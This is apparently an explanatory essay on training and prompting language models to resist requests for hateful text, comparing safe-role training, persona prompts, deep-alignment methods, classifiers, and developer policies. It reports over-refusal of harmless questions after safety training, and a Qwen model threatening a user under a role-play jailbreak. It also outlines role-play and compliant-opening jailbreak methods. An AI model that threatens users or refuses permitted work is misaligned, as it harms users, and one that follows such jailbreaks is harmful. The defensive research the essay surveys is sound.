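| Model | Harmful answers, average of five tests | Harmful answers after a compliant opening | Harmless questions answered in full |
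|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.7% / 1.8% | 65.1% / 23.3% | 24.4% / 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.3% / 8.7% | 42.6% / 16.5% | 30.0% / 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14.1% / 14.4% | 41.3% / 19.6% | 24.0% / 35.6% |
| LRC-4B | 22.2% / 18.8% | 12.7% / 5.0% | 49.6% / 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 20.6% / 21.9% | 17.2% / 28.6% | 26.4% / 42.8% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.9% / 3.5% | 6.7% / 1.9% | 56.8% / 66.4% |

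The safe role helped most after a compliant opening, which suggests that it affected more than the first words of an answer. But results were mixed for the two Instruct models, which had already been through their developer's post-training and are more like a commercial chatbot than the four base models are. One of the five tests used jailbreaks that include role-play. On that test, Llama gave harmful answers 13.7% of the time with the safe role, compared with 30.1% after ordinary refusal training. In Qwen3 4B Instruct, ordinary refusal training cut the rate from 7.2% to 1.3%, while the safe role left it at 7.2%.

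The last column shows that both kinds of training made the models less likely to answer harmless questions. The questions come from the part of XSTest with requests that sound dangerous but are not, such as how to kill a computer process. According to Pang and colleagues, the original models answered most of them. After the safe-role training, even the best model answered only two thirds in full.

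Some of the apparent safety came from refusing to answer. Without the everyday situations, the safe-role version of Gemma gave harmful answers only 0.7% of the time, but it fully answered only 9.6% of the harmless questions. Adding the situations raised these figures to 1.8% and 42.0%. Scores on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

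The comparison does not isolate the effect of the role. The two training sets had about the same number of tokens, but the safe-role set had roughly three times as many examples, and its refusals gave fuller moral reasons. Either difference could explain part of the improvement. Pang and colleagues also did not test whether their models could still write a convincing bigoted character, which might be hard for a model playing a character who never offends anyone.

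### Describing a safe character in the prompt

Developers can get part of this effect without training. Pang and colleagues put the description of their safe character in LRC-4B's system prompt, which lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 37.2% to 33.0%. Training the character into the weights lowered it to 18.8%.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a larger effect with a "Safety Monitor" persona. It raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 53.2% to 70.9%. A very short description of the persona raised the rate by only 8.9 points. In one example, a role-play prompt told Qwen2.5 7B to be a chatbot without restrictions, and the model threatened the user. With the safety persona, the model declined to play the part.

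Persona prompts can also make a model less accurate. Hu and colleagues found that describing the model as a subject expert reduced its MMLU score from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest description and to 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the description shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. They tested expert personas, so the Safety Monitor may have a different effect. But a developer who writes a longer description to make a model safer may also make it less accurate.

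As a remedy, Hu and colleagues trained a small addition to the model that learns when a persona improves the answer, applies the persona in those cases, and otherwise leaves the model unchanged. This relies on the addition detecting that a disguised harmful request needs the persona.

Two models in the study refused none of the harmful requests, with or without a persona. Their developers had trained them to imitate another model's written reasoning, and Hu and colleagues think this erased earlier safety training because the new data contained no refusals. In their account, a persona can only amplify behaviour that remains after training.

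A safety persona also has the same weakness as any protective system prompt. In Wolf and colleagues' theory, a user can outweigh such a prompt with a longer one.

### Staying cautious beyond the first words

A model whose safety depends on opening with a refusal has little protection once it starts answering in character. Qi and colleagues therefore proposed adding examples that ordinary training lacks, in which the model starts to comply with a harmful request and then refuses.

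Even a modest chance of stopping at each sentence can make a model much less likely to finish a long answer. If that chance is $r$, the model completes $n$ sentences with probability $(1-r)^n$. For ten sentences, this is 82% when $r$ is 2%, but only 11% when $r$ is 20%.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) strengthened the suppression of later tokens by dividing DPO training into stages. The researchers measured how strongly three trained models suppressed each token in 200 harmful answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method. The models trained in stages were also better at resisting attacks that supply a compliant opening. However, the 200 answers came from the same kind of data as the training examples, so the measurement does not show how deep the protection goes on unfamiliar role-play prompts.

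Developers may also be able to use a signal that the model already produces. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reinserted the formatting markers that normally come just before an answer partway through it, and used a probe to read the model's internal vectors at the inserted markers. The probe could distinguish harmful from harmless answers much more easily there than at the last word the model had written, and it became more accurate as the answer grew longer.

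Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play weakens the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the markers before the answer. A second check partway through the answer might still catch the harm, because by then the model can read its own harmful sentences as well as the role-play prompt.

These methods protect better against dangerous instructions than against abuse. Instructions for a crime may be useless if the model stops after three of ten steps, but an insult can be complete in one sentence. Mild prejudice may never trigger a refusal, because each sentence looks acceptable.

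### Checking the text from outside

Developers can use separate classifiers instead of relying on the model's own caution. An input classifier scores the user's request before the model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer before or while the user sees it. If a score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer or shows a refusal instead. A role that changes how the main model responds doesn't directly affect a classifier that receives only the finished answer.

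However, such a classifier cannot distinguish a racist speech in a novel from one in a threatening letter. If developers give it the whole conversation, it can take the story into account, but a user may then be able to mislead it by claiming to write a story, the same framing that misleads the model. This risk grows with the weight the classifier gives to context.

When hateful text is rare, even an accurate classifier can block more harmless text than hateful text. Suppose 1,000 of a million answers are hateful, and the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 950 hateful answers and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of what it blocks is harmless. A higher threshold would block fewer harmless answers but miss more hateful ones.

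The errors would also fall unevenly on users if the classifier shared the usual bias against African American English and harmless mentions of minorities.

Using two classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of hateful answers independently, only 1% get past both. But polite prejudice can get past several classifiers for the same reason, as the sentence about asylum and elections got past four different filters.

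### Novelists, teachers and researchers

Requests for prejudiced text can look much alike but have very different purposes. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives two examples. A model refused to suggest insults for a user to direct at Hindus in an online argument. But when asked to describe people mocking a disabled Japanese person, it wrote a short scene in which classmates imitate a boy's walk and one calls him an abusive name.

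The scene also describes the boy's humiliation and a girl's discomfort, so it could be useful in a novel or a lesson about bullying. But a user who only wanted the abusive name could copy it from the scene. The two requests also differ in the group they target, so these examples cannot show whether the model responded to the fictional form or protects one group more than the other.

A novelist needs a bigoted character to speak at length and without correction. Readers may learn more about a segregationist sheriff if he is charming and sure of himself than if he pauses to acknowledge that racism is wrong. Even when the model doesn't refuse, capping and safe-role training could spoil the speech by making the sheriff too reasonable. A writer may find this harder to work around than a refusal, because the model appears to have done what it was asked.

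Some refusals do a writer no harm. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) asked 22 creative writers for their reactions when an AI system declined harmless requests at different stages of their work. The researchers varied the tone of the refusals and whether they gave facts, gave an opinion or changed the subject, to learn whether declining could sometimes support creativity, for example by leaving more of the exploration to the writer. A writer who has already decided what a scene needs and cannot get it is in a different situation.

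History teachers can often avoid the problem, because a model can explain a propaganda speech in its ordinary voice. A teacher might ask which fears the speech exploited, how it described its victims and why listeners believed it. Such explanations keep a model close to the Assistant, so capping should interfere little. Capping is more of a problem when a class wants to question a simulated historical figure. If a simulated slaveholder sounds like a modern consultant, students may wrongly conclude that slaveholders never really believed what they said.

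Researchers who build hate speech detectors may need thousands of hateful examples, including polite and indirect ones, to find out what a detector misses. The examples don't need to be part of a story, and the request can look exactly like an attempt to produce abuse in bulk. Rewording the request cannot solve this, so a developer would do better to check who the researchers are and give them access to a less restricted model.

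A simple calculation shows when refusing everyone makes sense. Let $p$ be the share of a certain kind of request that comes from people who want to abuse somebody, $H$ the harm of answering one of those, and $B$ the benefit of answering a legitimate one. If the developer cannot tell the requests apart, refusing them all is better only if

$$pH > (1-p)B, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{H}{B} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

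If 5% of the people asking for a bigoted monologue have bad intentions, refusing everyone is worthwhile only if the harm of one bad answer is more than 19 times the benefit of one good answer. A single monologue may not reach that level, since anyone can write an insult without help. Thousands of posts that each target a named person could easily reach it. Limits on quantity and on real targets would address that harm while restricting novelists much less than a ban on prejudiced characters.

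### What developers allow

OpenAI's published *Model Spec* sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *OpenAI* (2025), prohibited the model from generating hateful content targeting protected groups, including slurs, insults and dehumanising language. It allowed depictions of such content in critical, analytical or other educational contexts, as long as they did not endorse or legitimise it. A separate rule on violent extremism allowed factual or critical discussion in news reporting, historical analysis and education.

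The exception clearly covers a teacher who wants a propaganda speech explained, and probably a researcher who wants labelled examples for analysis. It is less certain that it covers fiction, which it does not name. A novel can criticise a bigot through what happens to him, without any criticism in the scene where he speaks. A model that evaluates only that scene may classify the speech as legitimising hatred.

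OpenAI has revised the document several times since then, so the wording of these rules may have changed. The latest edition appeared on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared it with the previous edition and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the overall approach similar.

The order of authority is also essentially the same, and it limits what a role can do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. According to thezvi, the latest edition requires users to override some of these defaults explicitly but lets context alone override the weakest ones. A request to play a rude character could therefore be enough to change the model's tone, but no character could override a root-level rule.

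OpenAI has also given instructions on how to refuse. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' specifications, reproduces an example in which a user asks for racist jokes. The preferred answer is a one-line refusal, and the bad answer lectures the user about kindness. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October edition of OpenAI's instructions dropped most of the detailed guidance on style, possibly including this example.

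These rules describe OpenAI's aims and are not evidence of what its models do. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition.

Anthropic's equivalent document relies less on rules. In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write about the chance to help powerful AI models "embody the best in humanity". thezvi says the constitution emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI emphasizes principles and rules of action, and thinks the latest *Model Spec* has widened this difference by removing items such as kindness and love of humanity.

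When a novelist asks for a scene with a bigot, a model given a rule has to decide whether the scene falls within an exception, while a model given a character has to decide what a good person would do. Good people have written convincing bigots, so the answer depends on what the developer means by good. A character like Pang and colleagues', who never offends anyone, would probably refuse to write the sheriff's speech. A character with a novelist's judgement could write it and still refuse to help a user send it to a neighbour.
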